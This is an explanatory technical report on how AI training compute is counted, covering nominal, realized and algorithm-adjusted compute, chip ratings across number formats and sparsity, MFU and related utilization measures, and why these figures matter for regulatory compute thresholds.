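# Nominal and Effective Compute, and What the Gap Means for AI Oversight

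## How AI computing power is counted

Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic that goes into building and running an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most current models are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the parameters through training, in which computers run large amounts of data through the network and gradually adjust the parameters to reduce its errors. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so counting those operations gives a fair measure of a job's size.

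"Compute" can refer to three quantities, which can differ several-fold for the same training run. Nominal compute is the number of operations a set of chips could perform at the highest speed their maker states. Realized compute is the number of operations actually performed in training, which is lower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. Effective compute adjusts realized compute for the quality of the training method, since a better method produces the same ability with fewer operations. Regulators and forecasters use all three, sometimes without saying which.

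### An amount of work and a speed

The relevant chips are processors built to do many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for drawing images, or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed. Their work is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in floating-point form, a binary format similar to scientific notation. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the compute used for a model to the distance a car has traveled. In that analogy, FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

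Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the amount of work it does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is a trillion, or 10^12, FLOP). A week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Some researchers use a unit that already combines speed and time. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of training runs in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

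The notation is easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP, which is a total, and "FLOPS" for operations per second, which is a rate. Only the capitalization of the last letter differs. Even specialists make mistakes. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, has a footnote that expands FLOP as "floating point operations per second" and in the same sentence uses it for a total amount of compute.

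Speed also depends on the number format, the way a chip stores each number. The format's name usually gives its length in bits, or binary digits, so FP32 takes 32 bits, BF16 takes 16, FP8 takes 8 and FP4 takes 4. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less precise. The Kempner Institute's *MFU*, a documentation page for training software, lists Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and about 1,979 in FP8, so a speed rating is incomplete without its format. The operation count is less sensitive to format. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Moving a run from BF16 to FP8 might at best halve the time it takes, but the number of operations would stay the same.

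### Six operations per parameter per token

For the models behind chatbots, two numbers are enough to estimate the work of training. One is the number of parameters. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts the training text. Kaplan and colleagues gave the rule of thumb that the field still uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

These models are transformers, a type of neural network in which nearly all operations go into multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows where the factor of six comes from. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. These two operations count as 2 FLOP, so the forward pass takes 2 × parameters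 FLOP per token.

Training then requires a backward pass, which works from the last layer of the network to the first and finds how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. At each layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which the training software uses to adjust them. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because those are the outputs of the layer before it, where the same process is repeated. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass and takes another 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per parameter, and the forward and backward passes together take 6. The first layer doesn't need the input calculation because no layer precedes it, so Epoch AI counts its backward pass as the same amount of computation as its forward pass, instead of twice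 as much. This difference becomes small in a network with dozens of similar layers.

Inference has no backward pass, so it takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. By the rule, training it takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Using it takes about 7.6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, roughly one ten-trillionth of the training total. Dividing the training formula by the inference formula shows that total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, here about ten trillion. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, inference compute for widely used systems can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

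The rule leaves out part of attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to others in the same text. Comparing tokens with each other uses no parameters, and the compute it takes grows with the square of the text's length. How To Scale Your Model calculates that these comparisons take as much compute as everything else combined when the number of tokens in the text is eight times the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. For a model with a width of about 8,000, that is roughly 64,000 tokens. Below a few thousand tokens, the omission hardly matters.

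A larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. The formula should count only the parameters used for a given token, as the Kempner Institute's code does. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, counting them all would overstate its compute twentyfold.

### From rated speed to effective compute

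The formula calculates a training run's compute from the model. Someone who knows the hardware can instead calculate it from chips and hours, in three steps. For example, a training run might use 1,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with each chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is close to an H100 in BF16.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal compute, one chip | seconds × peak throughput | 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
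| Nominal compute, all chips | the same × 1,000 chips | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Realized compute | nominal compute × 40% utilization | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Effective compute | realized compute × algorithmic multiplier of 4 | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP by the older method |

Peak throughput is the highest speed the vendor states for the chip in a given number format. Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into the model. Engineers usually report it as model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. *Performance metrics*, from the manual of the open-source training library MaxText, defines MFU as the model's operations per second divided by the hardware's peak. The numerator includes only operations the model requires. Chips often recalculate intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory, and this repeated work keeps the chip busy without raising the MFU. The European Commission likewise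 lets developers leave repeated work out of their totals.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a training run on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose AMD processors were rated at 192 teraFLOP/s each. The researchers measured at most 125 teraFLOP/s per processor on a single matrix multiplication, about 109 when training on one node of eight processors, and 52 to 64 when training on 4,096 processors, which is 27% to 33% of the rating. The paper reports 41% to 51% because it divides by the measured 125 instead of AMD's 192. Both percentages are correct, but multiplying nominal compute by the higher one would overstate the computation performed by about half.

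Realized compute can be calculated from either the hardware or the model. EleutherAI, an open research group, equates the two calculations: number of chips × actual speed per chip × seconds of training = 6 × parameters × tokens. The 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the table would train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 5.8 trillion tokens. If a developer's hardware records and model description gave very different totals, at least one input would be wrong.

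The last step differs from the earlier ones because no chip performs the extra operations. An algorithmic multiplier is how many times more compute an older method would have needed to reach the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses this gain as a function f(C), where the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f(C). In the example f(C) is 4, so 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP spent with the new method match 1.4 × 10^25 spent with the old. Algorithmic gains can also be expressed as a rate. In the terms of *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), if new methods halve the compute needed for a fixed result every year, effective compute doubles every 12 months even on unchanged hardware.

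The gain is written as a function of C because some improvements help large runs more than small ones, so a multiplier measured in a small experiment may not hold for a run a thousand times its size. Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute is also relative to a chosen measure of performance, such as a model's prediction error on unseen text or its score on an exam. A method may yield a fourfold gain on one measure and a smaller gain on another. A figure for effective compute therefore needs a stated reference method and performance measure, and preferably a stated scale. *GATE* uses only a single number, the effective FLOP per actual FLOP at a given date, and Epoch AI lists this among the model's limitations.

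"Effective compute" has a second, unrelated use. Engineers often call the speed that a cluster sustains in practice its effective speed, and *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to these units, uses "effective throughput" in the same way. In that sense, effective compute would be what the table calls realized compute. The algorithm-adjusted meaning goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. In the example, realized compute is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the algorithm-adjusted figure is 1.4 × 10^25. The EU's AI Act presumes a model to be among the most capable at 10^25, which lies between the two, but the Act counts operations performed, so the example run stays under the threshold. From here on,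 "effective compute" means the algorithm-adjusted figure, and "realized compute" means the operations that the model required and received.

### Why governments measure compute

Governments want to identify the most capable models before those models cause harm, but capability is hard to measure, especially before a model exists. Compute is easier to measure because a developer can estimate it before training from the planned model or hardware, and a cloud provider can check it afterward without seeing the model's design. Compute also has a tested link to performance: Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error fell by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, provided developers divided that compute well between model size and data. And because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler argue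 on these grounds that training compute is the best first filter available, though they concede that it is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. EU law allows for this weakness. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes.

Compute figures serve three purposes in oversight. Rules on hardware speed, such as US export controls, apply to a chip's rating before anyone has run anything on it. Rules on operations performed set duties for a particular model based on its realized compute. Forecasts, and estimates by outsiders without access to a developer's records, start from chips, spending or published model sizes and often try to estimate effective compute. The gap between nominal and effective compute affects each use differently. Poor utilization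 does not change a chip's export status, but it lowers the operation count for a model trained on that chip and causes errors in forecasts that assumed higher utilization. A better algorithm changes neither the chip's rating nor the number of operations in a given run, but it can give a model below a legal threshold abilities that previously required a run above it.

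## Data-sheet ratings, number formats and sparsity

Nominal compute starts from a chip's peak throughput, which vendors work out from the chip's design:

peak throughput = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, has 6,912 ordinary arithmetic cores divided among 108 multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that make up a GPU, according to ALCF (2021), the supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory. That makes 64 cores per multiprocessor. In each clock cycle, a core can do one FP32 multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The chip's FP32 rating of 19.5 teraFLOP/s therefore implies a clock speed of 1.41 gigahertz (billion cycles per second).

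Neural networks mostly run on other circuits, called tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction. According to Nvidia's presentation of the A100, tensor cores process BF16 at 16 times the ordinary FP32 speed, so each multiprocessor performs 64 × 2 × 16, or 2,048, operations per cycle. Multiplying 2,048 by 108 multiprocessors and 1.41 billion cycles per second gives the A100's BF16 rating of 312 teraFLOP/s.

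The calculation assumes that every unit is busy on every cycle and that the clock never slows. Nvidia bases the A100's ratings on the boost clock, the highest speed the chip reaches when power and temperature allow. Real programs run below the rated speed because units wait for data and heavy arithmetic draws enough power to force the clock down.

The H100, which followed in 2022, has a BF16 rating of 989 teraFLOP/s, 3.2 times the A100's. According to Nvidia, each multiprocessor does twice as many operations per cycle as the A100's. More multiprocessors and a faster clock account for the remaining factor of 1.6. The H100 also added FP8, which doubles the rating again with the same clock speed and number of multiprocessors.

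### How a number fits into four bits

A floating-point number has three parts. The sign bit marks it as positive or negative, the exponent sets a power of two, and the mantissa holds the digits after the leading 1. More exponent bits widen the range of possible values, and more mantissa bits make the steps between them finer. BF16, FP8 and FP4 each use 1 sign bit. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. FP8 comes in two versions, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits and one with 5 and 2. FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit.

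In FP4, the bits 0 10 1 represent 3. The sign bit 0 means positive. The exponent bits 10 are binary for 2, from which the format subtracts a fixed 1, giving 2^1. The mantissa bit 1 adds one half to an implicit leading 1, and 1.5 × 2 = 3. The 16 possible patterns represent only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Most numbers in a network are far smaller than 0.5, so 4-bit formats add scaling factors. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes Nvidia's NVFP4 format, in which each block of 16 numbers shares one factor. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. Dividing by a factor of 0.005 turns it into 6, the FP4 maximum. A value of 0.012 in the same block becomes 2.4, which the chip rounds to 2 and later reads back as 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero.

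One unusually large number therefore reduces the precision of all the others in its block. MXFP4, an older open format, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's factor in FP8, with a second factor in FP32 for the whole matrix. The block factors raise storage to about 4.5 bits per number, which is why Nvidia quotes a memory saving of 1.8 times over FP8 instead of 2.

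Using fewer bits per number raises the rating for two reasons. The same wires and storage can deliver twice as many half-sized numbers to the arithmetic units in each cycle. Multipliers also shrink quickly as mantissas get shorter, so more of them fit in the same area of silicon. The A100's rating doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and doubles again from 8-bit to 4-bit, though its 8-bit and 4-bit formats hold only integers.

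However, the doubling is a design choice, and vendors can depart from it. On Nvidia's B300, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8. According to per-chip figures from Verda, a cloud company, the B300 processes 8-bit integers at about one thirtieth of its predecessor's speed.

### Structured sparsity

Many data sheets also list a higher speed that depends on zeros in the network. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can save time by skipping those multiplications if the locations of the zeros are given in advance. Structured sparsity requires the zeros to follow a set pattern. In Nvidia's version, known as 2:4, at least two of every four neighboring parameters must be zero.

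With parameters 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0 and inputs 2, 1, 3 and 1, the full sum is 0.9 × 2 + 0 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 0.6. A chip with structured sparsity stores only 0.9 and −0.4, along with their positions. It selects the first and third inputs and gets the same 0.6 from two multiplications. The rating still includes all four, so it doubles, although the chip does no more arithmetic per second. Nvidia calls the doubled figure "effective" teraFLOPS in its A100 table, which is unrelated to effective compute in the algorithmic sense.

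Trained networks seldom have zeros in this pattern, so developers must create them. If the four parameters had been 0.9, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.2, the correct sum would be 0.9, and replacing the two closest to zero with zeros would change it to 0.6. Further training can repair some of that damage in a finished model.

Using the pattern throughout training is harder. Parameters change at every step, and one that looked unimportant early may matter later. The backward pass also uses the parameter matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, and zeros that fit the pattern along the rows may not fit it along the columns. A third of the arithmetic works out how to adjust the parameters by multiplying inputs by error signals, and doesn't use the parameters' current values.

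There is little public evidence that developers use 2:4 sparsity in large training runs. Nvidia's recipe for NVFP4 training relies on rounding and scaling and does not use sparsity. In the specifications for Rubin, its newest chip, Nvidia gives dense speeds (speeds without sparsity) for training and a sparse speed only for inference. The dense rating is therefore the right one to use for a training run.

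### What drove the growth in ratings

The table gives ratings per chip in petaFLOP/s, dense first and sparse second. The A100 figures come from Nvidia's A100 data sheet. The H100 figures come from Nvidia (2023), which lists only the sparse values, and the dense values are half of those. The B200 and B300 figures are the totals in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 specifications divided by the number of chips.

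| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 / 0.62 | none | none |
| H100 | 0.99 / 1.98 | 1.98 / 3.96 | none |
| B200 | 2.5 / 5 | 5 / 10 | 10 / 20 |
| B300 | 2.5 / 5 | 5 / 10 | 15 / 20 |
| Rubin | 4 / not given | 17.5 / not given | 35 / 50 |

The B200 and B300 figures apply to Nvidia's 72-chip racks. On Nvidia's eight-chip boards, both chips have a dense BF16 rating of 2.25 petaFLOP/s, 10% lower than in the racks. Nvidia's figures for those boards work out to 9 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4 per B200 and 13.5 per B300.

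The V100, the A100's predecessor, had a top data-sheet rating of 0.125 petaFLOP/s, in a 16-bit format and without sparsity. Rubin's top rating is 50 petaFLOP/s, 400 times as high. The next table splits each generation's growth in top rating into three factors that multiply together: faster dense 16-bit arithmetic, a narrower format, and sparsity.

| Step | Highest rating | 16-bit, dense | Fewer bits | Sparsity |
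|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | × 5.0 | × 2.5 | × 1 | × 2 |
| A100 to H100 | × 6.3 | × 3.2 | × 2 | × 1 |
| H100 to B200 | × 5.1 | × 2.5 | × 2 | × 1 |
| B200 to B300 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |
| B300 to Rubin | × 2.5 | × 1.6 | × 1.46 | × 1.07 |
| V100 to Rubin | × 400 | × 32 | × 8.75 | × 1.43 |

The growth amounts to 8.6 doublings, of which 5 came from faster 16-bit arithmetic, 3.1 from using fewer bits and 0.5 from sparsity. Sparsity gave a one-time boost with the A100, and that boost has since shrunk. On the B300, sparsity raises the FP4 rating by only a third. Even much of the 16-bit gain came from larger chips. The B200 combines two pieces of silicon with a total of 208 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100, and can draw up to 1,200 watts instead of 700. Its BF16 rating per watt is only about 1.5 times the H100's.

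Comparisons across formats can mislead. Nvidia's article on the B300 advertises 7.5 times the performance of the H100, but this compares 15 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with 2 in FP8. With both chips in FP8, the ratio is 2.5. Labels are also sometimes wrong. Nvidia's DGX GB300 page lists 720 petaFLOP/s of FP8 "without sparsity" for 72 chips, or 10 per chip, but the company's article gives 10 as the sparse rate and 5 as the dense rate.

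A forecaster who used Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s rating as the speed of a BF16 training run would overstate the run's nominal compute by a factor of 12.5. US export rules account for number format by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation.

### Training in eight and four bits

A faster number format only helps if the model still learns, and models do learn in FP8. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in FP8 in 2024, and Nvidia's researchers followed DeepSeek's method when they needed an FP8 model for comparison. By 2025, they described FP8 training as widely adopted.

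In their NVFP4 experiment, the researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in FP8 and once mostly in FP4. For most of the run, the FP4 model's loss, or prediction error on unseen text, was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's. The gap widened to slightly above 1.5% near the end, when the adjustments to the model are smallest. The FP4 model scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, with 62.58% against 62.62% for FP8. It scored lower on coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, though the researchers suspect this difference is partly noise.

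The FP4 model was only mostly in FP4. The researchers kept 16% of the layers that do the large matrix multiplications in BF16, left the attention calculations in higher precision and stored the main copy of the parameters in FP32. They also changed how the chip rounds the error signals in the backward pass. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.4 into 2, and over millions of steps these rounding errors can add up in one direction. Stochastic rounding turns 2.4 into 3 with a probability of 40% and into 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.4. Before rounding, a random Hadamard transform mixes neighboring numbers to spread out any extreme value.

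The high-precision layers reduce the speedup. If 85% of the operations ran at four times the BF16 speed and 15% stayed in BF16, the work would take 0.15 + 0.85/4, or about 36%, of the original time. The speedup would be about 2.8 times instead of four, before counting the time spent on rounding and scaling.

In 2026 Nvidia used the method for full-sized models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training the larger model took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

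At three points in Ultra's training run, Nvidia switched a copy of the model to BF16 and continued training it for 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies' loss. This evidence is indirect because Nvidia did not train a second Ultra in BF16 from the start, and such a model might have done better than the copies. The run also became unstable late in training, but switching to BF16 did not fix this, so FP4 was probably not the cause.

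Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), researchers at Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and the software company Red Hat, made a more direct comparison in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* They trained two models on a trillion tokens each in both FP4 and BF16. With their best recipe, the final FP4 loss was less than 1.2% above the BF16 loss for an 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When they put every layer of the smaller model into FP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short trials do not reliably show which recipe will do best in a long run.

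The recipes are still improving. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's 2025 method and 0.59% with a refined one.

### How much a low-precision operation is worth

Scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and data, offer a way to put a value on these losses. A common form is

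loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in fewer bits has the same effect as making N smaller. *QuEST* (2025) puts this as a multiplier, replacing N with eff(P) × N, where P is the number of bits.

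Training compute is proportional to N × D, so on this account each P-bit operation counts as eff(P) operations at full precision. If eff were 0.8 for a 4-bit format (an invented figure), a chip that ran four times as fast in that format would do 3.2 times as much useful training per hour. This is why Kumar and colleagues suggest that training a larger model in lower precision may be the best use of a fixed budget. With the QuEST training method, about 4 bits gave the best trade-off.

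A single multiplier is too simple, though. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) tested the 2024 law and found that it deviated significantly from measured losses at low precision. The paper's replacement law treats exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size separately, and predicts that beyond some amount of data, further low-precision training makes a model worse. Nemotron 3 Ultra showed no sign of this. When Nvidia switched copies to BF16 after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, the initial gaps were 0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25%. But Nvidia kept Ultra's most sensitive layers in higher precision, and when Agrusa and colleagues ran experiments with every layer in FP4, the gap kept growing. They also describe earlier work, Quartet, in which rounding errors in the forward pass act like a loss of parameters and biased errors in the backward pass act like a loss of data.

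Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls by 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, making up the measured gap of 0.4% takes about 8% more compute, and making up the gap of 1.5% takes about a third more. An FP4 operation would then be worth roughly 0.75 to 0.92 of an operation in the format it replaces. The true value is probably lower, because no amount of compute removes the error E, so a given gap is a larger share of the error that training can reduce than of the total loss.

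If a rule counts all operations equally, as the European Commission's does, the total slightly overstates how much training a 4-bit model received. Forecasts based on chip counts could be further off, because the same chips could perform nearly three times as many operations in the same period depending on the number format, which developers don't always disclose.

### Measured speed, power and data

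Even a program that only multiplies large matrices runs well below the dense rating. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) timed low-precision multiplications on three recent Nvidia chips. Most reached at least half of the rated peak, but FP4 on the B300 reached less than a third with one Nvidia library and 48% to 52% with another. The choice of library alone can therefore change a chip's measured speed by more than half.

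Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, report similar figures in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. They multiplied a 131,072 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 16,384 matrix on a B300 in BF16, which takes 2 × 131,072 × 8,192 × 16,384, or 3.5 × 10^13, operations. With random numbers as the weights, the multiplication took 24.7 milliseconds. That is 1,420 teraFLOP/s, or 63% of the 2,250 teraFLOP/s rating for a B300 on an eight-chip board. With all the weights set to zero, it took 19.4 milliseconds and reached 80% of the rating. The gap widened when they split the work into eight smaller multiplications, as mixture-of-experts models require, with random weights reaching 50% and zeros 83%.

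The likelier explanation is power use, since the chip was not skipping the zeros as far as the researchers could tell. A circuit uses energy when its wires switch between 0 and 1, and a stream of identical numbers causes less switching than a stream of random ones. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse showed in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* that changing only the data can noticeably change the power a multiplication draws. According to Tao and colleagues, the changes approached 40%, but the running time hardly changed in tests at a size chosen to keep the chip below its power limit.

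At the limit, the chip slows its clock to protect itself. In a separate stress test, Tao and colleagues pushed B300 chips to this limit. Across the multiplications they tried, the clock fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz (million cycles per second) and the speed from 1,366 to 1,163 teraFLOP/s. Work per cycle hardly changed, at 1.16 to 1.19 teraFLOP/s for each megahertz. At that rate, the chips would need a clock of about 1,900 megahertz to reach the rated 2,250 teraFLOP/s, so most of the shortfall came from the slower clock and very little from idle units.

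Ujeniya found that computations on random numbers ran at a lower average clock frequency than computations on constant ones, and took longer. Tao and colleagues compared random numbers with zeros in a single run of five timed repetitions. They did not record clock frequency or power, so they leave the cause of the speed difference open. They recommend benchmarking every chip or program with the same realistic numbers, because zeros make the hardware look faster than it would be in training.

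A program can run slowly even when the chip is well below its power limit. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compared the B200 and B300 at the University of Chicago. When training an image model built from a few large matrix multiplications, both chips drew more than 90% of their power limit, and the B300 was 16% faster. On an older type of image model made of many small steps, the B300 drew 46% of its limit and ran at about a third of the B200's speed, even though the two chips have the same BF16 rating. The researchers suspect immature software or delays in launching each step. Ratings are also a poor guide to gains between generations. The B200's BF16 rating is about 2.5 times the H200's, but *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found it only 1.55 times as fast at training a small language model.

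Based on the Allen Institute's figures, a B300 would reach about 63% of its rating if it spent an entire BF16 training run on large multiplications and never waited for data.

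## How much of the rated speed a training run uses

Training runs fall well short of that 63% because they wait for data and part of their work is not large multiplications. In 2026 the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 B300 chips. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the chips ran at 21% of their BF16 rating when training ran smoothly. Slow periods after restarts lowered the average to 18%. Over the full 21.9 days, including the hours when the chips were not training, utilization works out to about 13%.

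### MFU from tokens per second

Developers rarely count a chip's operations directly. Training software logs how many tokens it processes per second, and the model's design determines how many operations each token requires. MFU follows from those two numbers:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak throughput)

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) gives the figures needed to calculate model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for DeepSeek's model. Its 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 3.16 million per second, and each token took about 250 billion operations. That makes 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s in total and 385 teraFLOP/s per chip. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same BF16 rating of 989 teraFLOP/s, so the MFU was 39%. MFU is also the ideal time for a training step divided by the measured time (MaxText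 manual). DeepSeek's steps took 19.9 seconds and would have taken 7.8 seconds at the chips' full rated speed.

Zhao and colleagues also report an MFU of 44% for the same run at the same speed. The two figures differ in how they treat attention. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so it needs only half of all token pairs. The lower figure includes only that half, while the higher one includes every pair, as some older training software does. The gap widens with the length of the text. According to MaxText, attention makes up about 10% of all operations for texts of 8,000 tokens and about 90% for 128,000, where counting every pair would nearly double the MFU. Reflection leaves token comparisons out of its MFU. Beam's reported MFU fell to 7.7% when it trained on texts of 512,000 tokens, but that figure omits a lot of attention arithmetic that the chips were doing.

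Conventions for the denominator also differ. CoreWeave, a cloud company, tells customers to use the dense rating for the format they train in. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of FP4 training by the chip's BF16 rating and calls the result "BF16 MFU". The result is a fair way to compare training speeds across formats, but it doesn't show how much of the chip's FP4 capacity the training used, and it could in principle exceed 100%.

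Others divide the achieved speed by a measured maximum, as the researchers on the Frontier supercomputer did. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that H100s training at 558 teraFLOP/s each reached 56% of their rated speed, or 70% of the highest speed that an engineering handbook says the chip achieves on matrix multiplication. A measured maximum can exceed the rating. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that one large matrix multiplication reached 108% of the advertised speed on Nvidia's 5060 Ti, a consumer card.

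### Two measures with similar names

Hardware FLOPs utilization, or HFU, counts every operation the chip performs for training, including the repeated work that MFU leaves out. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), by researchers at Nvidia, shows how far apart the two measures can be. Recalculating all the activations adds a second forward pass, which raises the work from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. With a model of 530 billion parameters on 280 A100 chips, a training step with full recalculation took 49.1 seconds. Recalculating only a part of the attention step that takes little compute reduced this to 37.8 seconds.

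The faster method had an MFU of 56% and an HFU of 57%. The slower one works out to an MFU of about 43% and an HFU of about 58%. HFU makes the two methods look about equally efficient, although the first trained the model 30% faster.

"GPU utilization", the percentage that monitoring tools display, is a much looser measure. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines it as the share of a sampling period, at most one second long, during which at least one kernel (a program on the chip) was running. A tiny kernel that uses a single multiprocessor is enough to show 100%. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, notes that a chip can also show 100% while it only moves data and calculates nothing. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) similarly notes that GPU utilization can stay high during memory-bound work while MFU drops.

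CoreWeave recommends watching the share of time that the tensor cores are active. This share is an upper limit on MFU when nearly all the model's arithmetic runs on those cores. Data-center operators sometimes use "utilization" for the share of time a server is doing any work, which Smolaks puts at about 80% for servers used in training. An inspector who multiplied nominal compute by a dashboard's utilization figure of 95% could overstate realized compute by a factor of two to five.

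### Losses within a training step

Between matrix multiplications, a transformer rescales values, applies simple functions to them and adds results together. Tensor cores don't do this work, and the usual formulas for MFU leave it out. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), which describes a training system at ByteDance, counts only matrix multiplications and attention. Time spent on other operations therefore lowers the MFU.

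That time goes mostly to memory traffic. When a chip multiplies two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, it uses each number in 16,384 multiplications. When it adds the same two matrices, it uses each number once, so it spends nearly all its time reading and writing. Engineers reduce the traffic by merging several simple steps into one kernel that reads the data once. Reflection did this for Beam. It also replaced a kernel for rescaling values, which had occupied so many multiprocessors that the kernels sending data between chips had to wait. The change cut the time per step by 10%. Communication also takes up arithmetic hardware. DeepSeek reserved up to 20 of each chip's multiprocessors for it during training.

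Large models do not fit on one chip, so developers often divide the layers into stages on different chips and pass the data through them like an assembly line. The later stages have nothing to do until the first data reaches them, and the earlier ones run out of work at the end. Splitting the data into small portions, called micro-batches, shortens these waits. It also helps to give each chip several separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, gives the resulting loss as

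idle time / working time = (stages − 1) / (slices per chip × micro-batches)

With 4 stages, 8 micro-batches and one slice per chip, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 3/8, so chips are idle for 27% of the total time. With two slices per chip, the ratio falls to 3/16 and the idle share to 16%. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) introduced a schedule of this kind in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* and reported that it sped up training by more than 10%. DeepSeek's chips still spent 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step idle in the pipeline.

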